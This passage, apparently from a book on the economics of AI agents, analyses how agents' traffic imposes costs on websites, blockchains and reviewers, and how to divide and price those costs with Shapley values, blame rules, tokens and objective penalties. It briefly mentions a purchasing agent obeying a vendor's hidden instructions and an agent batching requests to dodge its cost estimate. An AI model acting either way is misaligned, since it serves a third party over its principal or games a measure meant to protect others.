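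A comparison group can remove much of that variation. If a travel company blocks agents from its hotel pages in March but not from its car-hire pages, the car-hire pages can serve as the comparison group, because agents rarely use them and they run on separate servers.

| Average response time (invented figures) | February | April | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotel pages, agents blocked in March | 2.0 seconds | 1.4 seconds | −0.6 |
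| Car-hire pages, no change in policy | 1.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds | −0.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | **−0.4** |

The car-hire pages became 0.2 seconds faster for some other reason, perhaps because fewer people were planning trips. If the hotel pages would have sped up by the same amount anyway, blocking agents made them 0.4 seconds faster. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Several months of earlier data help to test its assumption, since load times on the two kinds of page should have risen and fallen together before March. The method also fails if blocking agents affects the comparison group. If the two services shared servers, for example, the car-hire pages would speed up too, and the estimate would be too small.

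An outage is harder to attribute. In May 2026, the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search Wikimedia's database of facts, partly failed. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, and may have contributed to the outage (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

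If 10,000 people had each lost ten minutes (both figures are invented), the lost time would be worth $30,000 at $18 an hour. How much of that loss to attribute to the agents depends on how the service would have performed without their queries. They are responsible for all of it if the server would have coped, and for none if it would have failed anyway. The wording "may have contributed" is consistent with either case. The harm from the stale answers is even harder to value, because the people who relied on them may never have found out that they were stale.

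### Spending on defence

The total cost should include what people spend to avoid trouble they expect from agents, even when that spending prevents every delay. According to Greig, Wikimedia says that cleaning up after AI agents is a growing part of its staff's work. Wikimedia was also concerned about how much effort it took to discover what the agents had done.

People who run small sites can spend much of their working time fending off crawlers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes how open-source projects, including SourceHut, a site for software developers, are struggling with aggressive crawlers. SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that fending them off took between 20 and 100 per cent of his time in any given week.

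Defences also take time from people who have done nothing wrong. If a site makes a million visitors a month prove they are human, and the test takes five seconds, the visitors lose $25,000 worth of time a month at $18 an hour. A seller whom a website mistakes for a bot may lose an afternoon. The site's accounts will include what it paid for the test but not the time people lost.

To avoid double counting, a site's total cost should include its spending on protection and only the delay that remains. A site that spends $2,000 to cut the cost of delay from $5,000 to $1,000 has a total cost of $3,000, not $7,000 or $8,000, because nobody bore the delay it prevented. Every site needs some protection against criminals, so only the spending that agents add should count. A fixed subscription for protection belongs in the yearly total but not in a charge per request, because it doesn't rise with each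 request.

### The fourteen problems on Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out 14 problems that agents create for websites. Rijo's summary, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), reports that site operators bear nearly all of the costs and often see only the agent, not the person behind it. His examples include disputed orders, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing the adverts.

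However, the site's loss differs from the external cost. The test from the second section separates them by distinguishing the loss of a real resource from money that only changes hands.

| Problem for the site | What the site loses | What is used up |
|---|---|---|
| A customer disputes an order that an agent placed | The refund, postage and staff time | Postage, staff time and any fall in the value of returned goods |
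| Someone abuses a customer's password through an agent | Refunds and staff time | Time spent investigating and restoring the account |
| An agent reads an article and nobody sees the adverts | Advertising income and server capacity | Server capacity |

An advertiser that isn't charged for an unseen advert keeps its money, so the publisher's lost income is mostly a transfer. It could still lead to a net loss later if publishers stop producing articles that readers value at more than they cost to write, because readers would lose more than anyone else gained. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40 per cent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. They don't compare these sites with similar ones that crawlers left alone, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

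Cloudflare's list mainly covers agents that run on an operator's computers. Cloudflare puts agents that run on a user's own machine in a separate category, which includes OpenClaw, the platform in the Melbourne gym case. Its argument about capacity applies to both kinds, because sites plan for visitors who lose patience, and agents continue despite friction that would drive a person away.

### Subtracting what agents bring

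Some agents buy things. Suppose one search in ten leads to a hotel booking for a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken, and the site makes $3 on each booking. An average search then brings in 30 cents, twice the 15 cents in server costs for a search of 50 requests. The site would have a financial reason to admit the agent, but its other users would lose 45 cents' worth of time and get nothing in return.

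The same commission shouldn't count if the traveller would have booked through the site by hand, because the agent added no sale. It also shouldn't count if the booking came from a rival site, because the rival lost as much as the site gained. An owner can estimate the new sales with the comparison used for delay, by checking whether total bookings fell more on the pages that agents could no longer reach than on the pages they still could.

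### Races between trading algorithms

Financial markets record every order with a price and an exact time, so researchers have been able to measure external costs there in money. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) is the best-known measurement, though it predates today's AI agents and concerns simpler trading algorithms.

When news changes what a share is worth, the offers already posted on an exchange are out of date. Fast firms rush to trade at the old price, and the firms that posted the offers rush to cancel them. Whoever reaches the exchange first wins. Ordinary market data include the winner's trade but not the attempts that came too late, so they don't show that there was a race.

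Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They searched the messages for races, moments when two or more firms went for the same offer almost simultaneously and at least one failed. To estimate how much winning a race was worth, they compared the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

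They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each was worth very little, but races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They cost investors roughly 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on $10,000 of trading. Market rules that eliminated the races would cut investors' cost of trading by about 17 per cent. Scaled up to stock markets worldwide, the sums at stake were about $5 billion a year.

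Most of that $5 billion is a transfer from slower traders and investors to the winners. The net loss is what firms spend to win, such as on faster cables and engineers' salaries, plus the value of trades that investors give up because trading costs more. Firms may spend much of the $5 billion competing for it, but the messages don't show how much. The study therefore measures the races' cost to investors well but is only a rough guide to the waste.

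The method also works for agents that compete for tickets or appointments. The booking site needs to store failed attempts, with exact times, because records of successful bookings alone don't show this competition. It can then count how many agents tried to book each place and how many people lost it to an agent.

### Bots that fill up a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers store and check. It can process only a limited amount of work at a time, and users pay fees for that work, which Ethereum and related networks measure in units called gas. Trading bots look for small price differences between exchanges on the network. Where fees are low, a bot can send a stream of transactions that each check the prices and trade only if there is a profit. Most find no profitable trade, but the network still has to process them.

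In *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025), Flashbots, a company that researches and builds systems for this kind of trading, used public transaction records to compare the bots' share of computing work, measured in gas, with their share of fees. On leading networks of one common design, bots used more than half of the gas and paid less than a tenth of the fees, so they paid less than a ninth as much per unit of gas as everyone else.

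Flashbots found that bots took up almost all of the capacity added to Base, one of these networks, between November 2024 and February 2025. Extra capacity lowers the price of searching, and bots then search more, so adding servers may not solve congestion.

The external cost of a failed search depends on how full the network is, so low fees alone don't prove that the cost is large. When the network has spare capacity, a failed search delays nobody, and the cost is the computing that each machine on the network has to repeat. When the network is full, other users wait or pay more. The higher fees are a transfer to whoever collects them, but the waiting and the abandoned transactions are real losses. Flashbots measured how much capacity the bots used, but expressing the cost in money would also require putting a value on these effects. Like Cloudflare, Flashbots has an interest in the answer,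 because it designs auctions meant to replace this kind of searching.

### Applications, messages and bug reports

Human attention is also a shared resource, and it is harder to expand than server capacity. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. An AI system can write a tailored cover letter at almost no cost, so applicants send more of them, and employers spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person.

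An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. An application that takes two hours to write costs the applicant $36 if their time is worth $18 an hour. If the job is worth $3,600 more to them than their next-best option, applying is worthwhile only when their chance of getting it is above 1 per cent. If an agent writes the application for 10 cents, applying is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.003 per cent. The employer still needs two minutes to read each application, which at the same hourly rate costs 60 cents, six times what the applicant now spends.

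Congestion also destroys information. A letter used to show that the applicant was serious because it took two hours to write, but an agent can now write one in ten seconds. Shahidi and colleagues point out that it may be rational for each person to have an agent send messages, make offers or apply for jobs in bulk, even though these actions are valuable partly for what they signal. Serious applicants then bear the further burden of finding another way to stand out.

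Measured cases are scarce, because few people log the time they spend reading unwanted messages. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave specific figures in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). His project paid people who reported security flaws, and in the first half of 2025 it received about two reports a week. About 20 per cent were what he called AI slop, meaning plausible-looking reports of flaws that did not exist, and only about 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a small security team for half an hour each, and sometimes for as long as three hours.

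A false report therefore takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of skilled work, or $75 to $600 at $50 an hour. If the team received two reports a week and a fifth of them were slop, it would lose between about 30 and 250 hours a year. The range is wide because of the hours per report, which Stenberg estimated and did not time.

Human reports were also likely to waste the team's time. Most of the useless reports were not AI slop, and even if every genuine report came from a person working without AI, only about 6 per cent of the non-slop reports would have been right. AI adds to the team's work through the extra reports, and perhaps through the time it takes to dismiss a fluent fake. But later in 2025, researchers using AI tools sent Stenberg's team lists of suspected faults that led to dozens of real fixes. A full account would subtract the value of those fixes from the burden AI adds.

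Curl stopped paying for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send bad reports. Honest researchers also lost their rewards. That loss is a transfer, because the money stays with whoever funded the scheme. But if some of those researchers now look for flaws elsewhere, the people who rely on curl will bear a real loss.

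## Dividing a joint cost among many agents

A site owner who knows that an outage cost other people $90 still has to decide how much to charge each agent. This is hard when the harm is joint, meaning that each agent's requests would have done little or no damage alone. The most obvious way to divide a joint cost can charge the agents three times the loss in total or nothing.

### Three agents and one outage

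Suppose agents A, B and C each send the reservation site a burst of searches at the same moment. The agents act for different principals and don't know about one another. The site goes down, and its other users lose $90 worth of time. If the server can handle two bursts but not three, the outage requires all three agents (the all-three case). If it can handle only one, any two agents are enough to cause the outage (the any-two case).

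Removal accounting charges each agent the total cost minus what the cost would have been without that agent. In the all-three case, removing any one agent prevents the outage, so each agent owes $90 and the site collects $270 for a $90 loss. In the any-two case, the site still goes down if one agent is removed, so each agent owes nothing. The forgotten hold on the last hotel room had the same problem, because a second agent was ready to place the same hold.

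The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. It imagines the agents arriving one at a time and records how much cost each adds on arrival. An agent's share is the average of that added cost over all possible orders of arrival. Three agents can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who adds the $90 in the all-three case | Who adds the $90 in the any-two case |
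|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | C |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | B |

Each agent appears twice in each column, so its share is 2/6 of $90, or $30, in both cases. The three shares add up to the loss.

The shares are equal only because the agents are alike. Suppose instead that A's burst is twice the size of B's or C's, and the server can handle two of the smaller bursts. A alone does no harm, and neither do B and C together, but A with either of them brings the site down. A adds the $90 in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so A owes $60 and the others $15 each. Removal accounting would charge A the full $90 and B and C nothing, although A would have done no damage without them.

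For any number of agents n, the formula is:

*share of agent i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [cost(S and i) − cost(S)]*

The sum runs over every group S of the other agents, including the empty group, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i. With its double burst, A adds $90 when it arrives after B alone (1/6 of orders), C alone (1/6) or both B and C (1/3). These fractions add up to two-thirds, so A's share is $60.

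*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the unique fair rule for dividing a joint cost, meaning that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, agents with identical effects pay the same, an agent that never adds any cost pays nothing, and an agent's share of two separate losses combined is the sum of its share of each. None of these conditions depends on what an agent intended or how easily it could have held back.

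### A fair bill can be a weak deterrent

Suppose each burst is worth $40 to the agent's principal. In the all-three case, the best outcome is for one agent to hold back, because the other two bursts are together worth $80 and the site stays up. If all three agents go ahead, the bursts are worth $120 but the outage costs $90, which leaves $30.

If each agent expects to pay its Shapley share, all three go ahead, because each gains $40, pays $30 and ends up $10 better off than if it had held back. A removal charge of $90 would turn the $40 gain into a $50 loss, so one of them would do better to stay away, and the other two would then owe nothing. The VCG mechanism uses charges of this kind.

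When agents are identical, each agent's Shapley share is the average cost. As with delays on a busy server, the average is a suitable amount to claim in damages, but a charge set at that level can be too low to prevent the harm.

### What it costs to compute

Using the formula requires knowing what every possible group of agents would have cost. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, while 20 form more than a million and 100 form more than 10^30. In CEO Arena, removing each of the eight models in turn took nine lineups per seed, including the one with all eight, whereas calculating Shapley shares would have taken 256.

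Analysts usually estimate the shares from a random sample of orders instead. In the all-three case, an agent's share in each sampled order is either $90 or nothing. With 100 orders, the estimate is typically off by about $4 from the true $30, and with 10,000 by about 40 cents. The calculation is also much easier when agents are interchangeable, because only the number of agents matters.

A larger difficulty on a live site is that the server log records only what A, B and C did together, so it can't show directly whether A and B alone would have been enough to cause the cost. To work that out, the owner needs a model of the server or a test that reproduces the load. The owner can skip this step if the three bursts were identical, because each agent then owes $30 whether or not two would have been enough. Otherwise, each agent's share depends on the model.

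### Robots that are harmless alone

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) looked for a method that needs less computation than the Shapley value, which they judged impractical for a few hundred agents. They studied robots that cause harm only in combination. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor at once block the way for human workers, though one robot would not. The robots plan badly because their models of the task don't include the workers.

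In their method, each robot first plans the best way to do its own job. A central monitor, which has a model of the harm, then calculates a penalty for the combined plan. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, a second program divides it among the robots:

*b = ½ × (worst possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved)*

*blame = current penalty × b ÷ the sum of b over all robots*

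The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The program finds the lowest penalty a robot could have achieved by changing only things that the robot controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf, and leaving the other robots as they were. Each robot then plans again with its own penalties included, but it avoids harm only as far as it can without doing its job worse by more than a set margin.

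This rule also assigns $30 to each agent in both the all-three and any-two cases of the $90 outage, if $90 is the worst possible penalty. When A sends a double burst, A owes $45 and the others owe $22.50 each, a more even split than the Shapley value's $60, $15 and $15. The rule also assigns some blame to agents that made no difference. If a fourth agent had been on the site in the all-three case without affecting the outage, it would owe $12.86. That might be tolerable if the figure is used only in a robot's planning, but it would be hard to justify as an actual charge.

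The penalties also cover only the original plans. If every robot avoids one corridor, they may block another that had no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore trained a model on these penalties to predict penalties in new situations.

They tested the method in three simulated settings: underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots working near rubbish bins, and the warehouse. When half of the robots replanned, the method resulted in less harm than the alternatives in all three settings. Without the added prediction step, solving a problem with 100 robots took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

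Two real robots were also tested on a delivery task whose layout made some harm unavoidable. Without any penalty, the robots were in harmful situations 40.3 per cent of the time. A rule based on the difference each robot makes, much like removal accounting, reduced this only to 38.9 per cent. The new method, with the prediction step, reduced it to 10.3 per cent. This is a large difference, although the test was small, with only two robots on one map.

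All of this assumes a single owner who can install the monitor and make every robot replan. A reservation site can't do either with agents that belong to strangers.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) returns to the Shapley value, using it to divide responsibility when actions have uncertain results. It shows that an agent's share never falls when its influence grows. It also examines how agents would choose their strategies if they knew how responsibility would be divided.

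According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the usual way to measure what each language-model agent contributes to a team is to alter the system, run it again and compare the results, but an agent's contribution depends on the workflow. If one agent must find a room before another can pay for it, an order of arrival that puts the payment first is impossible. Rerunning the team may also produce a different conversation from the one that caused the damage.

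### Who was responsible?

Dividing a cost and assigning responsibility can give different answers. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses a common definition of responsibility, based on the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did.

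If it takes all three agents to bring the site down, each could have guaranteed that it stayed up by staying away, so all three are responsible. If any two are enough, no agent could have guaranteed this alone, because the other two could still have brought the site down, so none is responsible. Under the Shapley value, each agent pays $30 in both cases.

Mohsen and Naumov's example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes: the first in A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. When all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish in every lake survive, because the other two may pick the same lake. So no factory is responsible, whatever happens. Mohsen and Naumov call this kind of harm a responsibility gap.

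Taking turns reduces, but does not eliminate, the cases in which fish die and no factory is responsible. Suppose the first factory uses Lake A and the second Lake B. The third can still save all the fish by using Lake C, so it is responsible if it uses Lake A instead. But if the second factory uses Lake C, the third can use only A or C, and fish will die either way. Nobody is responsible under the definition, because neither of the first two factories could have guaranteed a safe outcome when it chose. Fish die in six of the eight possible sequences of choices, and in four of those six no factory is responsible.

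Suppose the third factory then picks Lake A, and the dead fish were worth $90. If we compare each factory's choice with dumping nothing, the Shapley value charges the first and third factories $45 each, because their waste killed the fish, and charges the second nothing. But the second factory's choice made the deaths unavoidable. Mohsen and Naumov accept that one might blame it for this, but they treat that as a different form of responsibility. Authorities that agree on all the facts could therefore bill the first and third factories, blame the second, or find nobody responsible.

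Giving one company control of the second and third factories removes the gap, since that company can always keep the three loads apart, but giving it the first and second does not. In a larger version, AI agents direct six factories, and a lake's fish die only if four of the factories use it. If three agents each control two suitably chosen factories, at least two agents are responsible whenever fish die, so each of those two could have prevented the harm alone. Mohsen and Naumov call this two-oversight, which protects against a single faulty agent. They prove that if some division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, then some division among just k agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding one.

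This is useful to an operator designing a team of agents, because the operator decides which agent controls what. A website can't divide control among its visitors' agents in the same way, but it can stop them from all acting at once, for example by making them queue.

### Tracing the harm to an agent

Every method so far assumes that the site knows which agents were there and what each one did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that nobody can apply a liability rule to a harm they can't trace to an actor, so there must first be a record connecting decisions to actions. A claimant must link the loss to an action, the action to an agent, and the agent to somebody who can pay. The paper also argues that an operator that expects no one to make those links has little reason to prevent the harm, however strict the law is.

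The record the book describes covers the data the agent read, its inferences, its decision, the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For example, the purchasing agent that obeyed a vendor's hidden instructions would look careless if the record included only its orders. Tracing those orders to the vendor would require a record of the pages the agent had read.

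Small errors build up as agents hand work to one another. In an illustration from the book, each agent loses 3 per cent of what the principal intended, so a chain of five loses about 14 per cent. If the record covers only the last agent, that agent appears to have made the whole error.

The argument doesn't quite hold for every liability rule. Courts have sometimes split a loss among drug makers by market share when the victims couldn't tell whose product had harmed them. A site could likewise split the cost of an outage among operators by their share of the traffic. But it would still have to identify which operators sent the traffic, and a careful operator would pay the same rate as a careless one.

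The evidence is split between the site, which has records of the requests, and the operator, which has records of the instructions and decisions behind them. Somebody has to match the two sets of records, which requires an identifier that appears in both.

### Finding one user behind a shared agent

A site that can't tell one operator's users apart may divide a cost differently. Suppose A and B belong to two customers of one operator, and the site treats them as a single visitor. In the all-three case, the site now counts two parties, both necessary for the outage, and charges each $45. C's share rises from $30 to $45 only because A's and B's owners use the same operator. In the any-two case, the operator's combined traffic is enough to bring the site down, so the operator owes the full $90 and C owes nothing.

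Cloudflare addressed this problem in November 2026, in the paper that listed 14 problems agents cause for websites. The paper starts from what it calls the Intermediation Principle, under which a site and its user should have the same business relationship, and everyone the same security duties, whether or not the user goes through an agent. Rijo reports that in practice, sites would need tools to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent. The agent and its operator must be accountable too, because an agent can do things that no user could.

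Cloudflare argues that the older remedy, blocking an intermediary and asking its users to switch it off, will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. It announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take its ideas to standards bodies, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but did not name the members. Both the proposal and the list of problems mainly concern agents that run on an operator's computers.

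*Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, by Jin-Hee Lee, describes an existing tool called a hashed user ID. Cloudflare runs the username from a site's login through a function that turns it into a scrambled code, and does not keep the username. The same username always gives the same code on one site but a different code on another. A site can use the codes to see which accounts are most active and block one of them without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

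The code helps divide a cost only if people log in. A traveller's agent that searches for rooms without an account has no username to scramble. One person may also hold several accounts, although Lee points out that creating believable new ones takes more effort than changing an internet address.

The main objection is privacy. Operators can already sign their agents' requests with Web Bot Auth, which proves which platform a request came from. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) warned that extending this system to identify individual users would create an "unacceptable privacy risk". A single identity used across sites would let those sites combine their data about a person. The hashed ID avoids most of this risk, because the codes differ between sites and each site already has its own users' names. But if sites come to depend on accounts, they may require a login for pages that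 anyone can now read. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) predicts this outcome if nothing better replaces today's methods of detecting bots.

Cloudflare prefers to limit what each user can do without identifying them. An AI platform might give each user 100 tokens an hour. The agent submits one token with each request, and the site checks that the token is genuine and unused but can't tell whose it is. In the booking example, a limit of 50 tokens per traveller would produce the best number of requests.

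With simple tokens, a site that spots an abuser can't cancel the ones that person still holds. Newer designs under discussion at the IETF replace the batch of tokens with a credential that the site renews after each use, so the site could decline to renew an abuser's. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe a related scheme in which a site that knows a user vouches for them anonymously and their agent presents the token elsewhere.

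Cloudflare acknowledges that a system of anonymous tokens for proving one fact about a user can be extended to other facts, such as owning a recent device or having an Apple or Google account, and could shut out people who can't prove them. The tokens also can't help divide a cost afterwards. If an outage happens despite the limits, the site can count the tokens agents used, but it can't tell whether they came from three users or thirty.

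## Putting the cost into the agent's own objective

Dividing a cost among agents happens after the harm, and it needs a record of which agents were involved. A developer can avoid both problems by making an agent weigh other people's losses before it acts. The agent then maximises:

*task reward − w × estimated external cost*

The task reward measures how well the agent does its principal's job. In the booking example, it is the traveller's gain minus the cost of computing. The estimated external cost is a forecast of what an action will cost everyone else, and the weight w sets how much that cost matters. The agent ignores other people when w = 0 and counts a stranger's dollar as much as the principal's when w = 1. Krakovna and colleagues' side-effect penalty has the same form, but it penalizes deviation from a baseline instead of people's losses.

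| Weight (invented booking example) | Score for 0 requests | Score for 50 | Score for 100 | Agent's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | **50** |
| 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.60 | 0 |

The agent sends 50 requests, the best number, at any weight between one-sixth and seven-sixths. This range matches the one for the Pigouvian charge, because one-sixth of 1.2 cents is 0.2 cents and seven-sixths is 1.4 cents. At a weight of 2, the agent doesn't search at all, which costs the traveller 70 cents and saves other people 60 cents.

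Unlike a charge, a penalty in the agent's objective transfers no money. The traveller keeps all 70 cents of the net gain from 50 requests, compared with 10 cents under the charge. The site and its users still lose 60 cents, and nobody has collected money that could compensate them.

The traveller chooses the task, and the developer or operator usually chooses the weight. The estimate of the harm has to come from someone who can see it. In the earlier queueing example, one more request cost visitors between 0.1 and 1.6 cents' worth of time, depending on how busy the server was. An agent can't see how many people are waiting. A site could publish its current cost per request, though it would have a reason to exaggerate it.

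A poor estimate can also lead the agent to cause harm that the estimate leaves out. Suppose the estimate is 1.2 cents per request, and the agent finds that it can request a month of listings at once, which takes the server as long as 40 ordinary requests. By making two of these large requests, the agent reduces its estimated cost to 2.4 cents without reducing the real cost to other people, which is about 96 cents. Similarly, if the estimate covers only requests, free holds on rooms add nothing to it, however many guests the hotels turn away as a result.

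### Counting what others can still do

One way to estimate the cost to others is to consider how well they could do after the agent has finished. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds this estimate into agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. It starts from an earlier observation by Dario Amodei and others that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

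At every step but the last, the agent receives its own reward multiplied by a number α₁. At the last step it receives:

*α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)*

The value function V gives the total reward someone can expect to collect from a given state onwards. The agent may not know who will come after it or what they will want, so it uses a list of possible value functions and the probability P(V) of each. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own reward and other people's.

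Suppose a booking agent is about to finish its task while still holding the last room in town. There is a 50 per cent chance that the next traveller wants the room and would gain $10 from it; otherwise, nobody wants it. The hold therefore lowers the expected value for other travellers by $5. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent cancels the hold if cancelling costs less than $5. A penalty based on the final state counts this harm no matter when the agent placed the hold, whereas a penalty that compares each step with doing nothing misses it once the hold is in place.

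The formula also rewards the agent for making other people better off, so the agent may do favours nobody asked for. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that counts only losses, by capping each person's value at what it was when the agent started. Another version uses only the value function that gives the lowest result, to guard against rare disasters.

In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a small grid world. Each needed wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. They lost a point for each step. The first agent was learning, while the second followed a fixed routine and lost a further 100 points if it never got the key. Because the agents acted at the same time, the first agent's reward included a share of the second's reward at every step instead of a value at the end.

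| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second agent go first |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂, its concern for the second agent, exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent gives up eight points so that the second can gain eight, a transfer that leaves their total unchanged.

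Another of their examples shows a high weight destroying value. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second agent's points a weight of 0, it takes the short path, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. The fence prevents a loss of 20 points, but the first agent counts that loss as 200.

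The method counts other people's losses only at the last step, so the agent may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, future rewards count in full and finishing is always possible. An agent whose operator pays for its computing by the minute might roughly meet the first condition, but one that runs for free would not.

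They also acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain realistic value functions for other people, or how to compare one person's points with another's. In the key experiment, they wrote the second agent's rewards themselves. A hotel-booking agent would have to guess what thousands of strangers want, and it would give no weight to anyone missing from its list. The coefficient can also be negative, which would make the agent try to leave other people worse off.

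### A planner that learns the taxes

When many agents affect one another, a central program can adjust all of their objectives together. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained such a program, which they call a tax planner. It observes the whole environment and every agent's actions, then sets a tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent:

*adjusted reward = own reward − tax rate × own reward + allowance rate × all tax collected*

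Suppose one agent picks ten apples, worth one point each, while another earns nothing for cleaning the river that waters the trees. After a 40 per cent tax, the picker keeps six points. The cleaner receives the full allowance of four points, which makes cleaning worthwhile. The agents learn to maximise their adjusted rewards, while the planner learns to maximise the total of everyone's original rewards and incurs a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance over time.

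Nobody has to tell the planner how much harm each agent does, because Hua and colleagues argue that maximising the total leads it to the optimal Pigouvian tax. They define an agent's externality as:

*the best possible total reward − the total if this agent acts as it did and all the others act optimally*

In the booking example with one agent, the total peaks at 10 cents with 50 requests and falls to minus 40 cents with 100. The formula therefore gives 50 cents for sending 100 requests. The second 50 requests cost other people 60 cents, but the formula subtracts the traveller's 10-cent gain, so it measures the net loss to everyone, not the external cost.

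That difference can make the tax too low. Suppose an action gains an agent 10 points and takes 15 from others. The total reward falls by 5, so an agent taxed by that amount is still 5 points ahead and takes the action. A Pigouvian tax of 15 would have deterred it.

The planner in the experiments doesn't use this formula directly, so it can learn a higher rate if that raises the total. Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximises the total will arrive at taxes "qualitatively" equivalent to the optimal ones. They argue that if any agent still preferred an action that lowered the total, some other set of taxes would produce a higher total, so the planner would not yet have found the maximum. The proof treats the other agents' actions as a fixed part of the environment. In a real market, those agents would react, as the companies in CEO Arena did.

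Even where the proof applies, it shows only that the taxes lead to the right actions, not that they equal the harm. Any charge between 0.2 and 1.4 cents makes the booking agent send 50 requests, so a planner that uses only totals can't distinguish a charge of 1.2 cents from one of 0.5. A learned tax may therefore work well as an incentive but be a poor estimate of the damage for a compensation claim.

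In Escape Room, one of the method's two test games, an agent that opens the door earns 10 points, but only if enough other agents pull a lever and lose a point each. Selfish agents wait for someone else to pull it. The best total is 9 points with two agents, when one must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two must pull it. LOPT agents reached the best total in a single step in both versions. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. Agents that learned to reward one another came close to the best total but were less stable.

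In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple, and apples stop growing if nobody removes waste from the water. LOPT came close to the best total with two agents and also worked with five on a larger map. In one run with five agents, two only harvested, one became a full-time cleaner and two did both. LOPT taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance.

A tax planner works only where one owner controls every agent, as does the central monitor in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robot experiments. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work. Their planner also maximises only the total reward of the agents in the game. If the waste made people downstream ill, their losses would not count unless someone added them to that total.

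### Letting the harmed party pay

The person who bears a cost can also change an agent's objective from outside, by offering it money to behave differently. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* models one agent and one harmed party, who both learn from experience. The paper calls the harmed party the principal, a common term in economics for someone who pays another to act. At each step, the harmed party offers a payment for each possible action, and then the agent chooses. The payment for the chosen action is added to the agent's reward and subtracted from the harmed party's, so it cancels out when the two are added together.

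The smallest payment that will persuade an agent to take an action is:

*minimum payment = value to the agent of its best alternative − value to the agent of the action*

If the agent would already choose the action, the payment is zero. In the booking example, the traveller nets 80 cents from 100 requests and 70 cents from 50, so the minimum payment for sending 50 is 10 cents.

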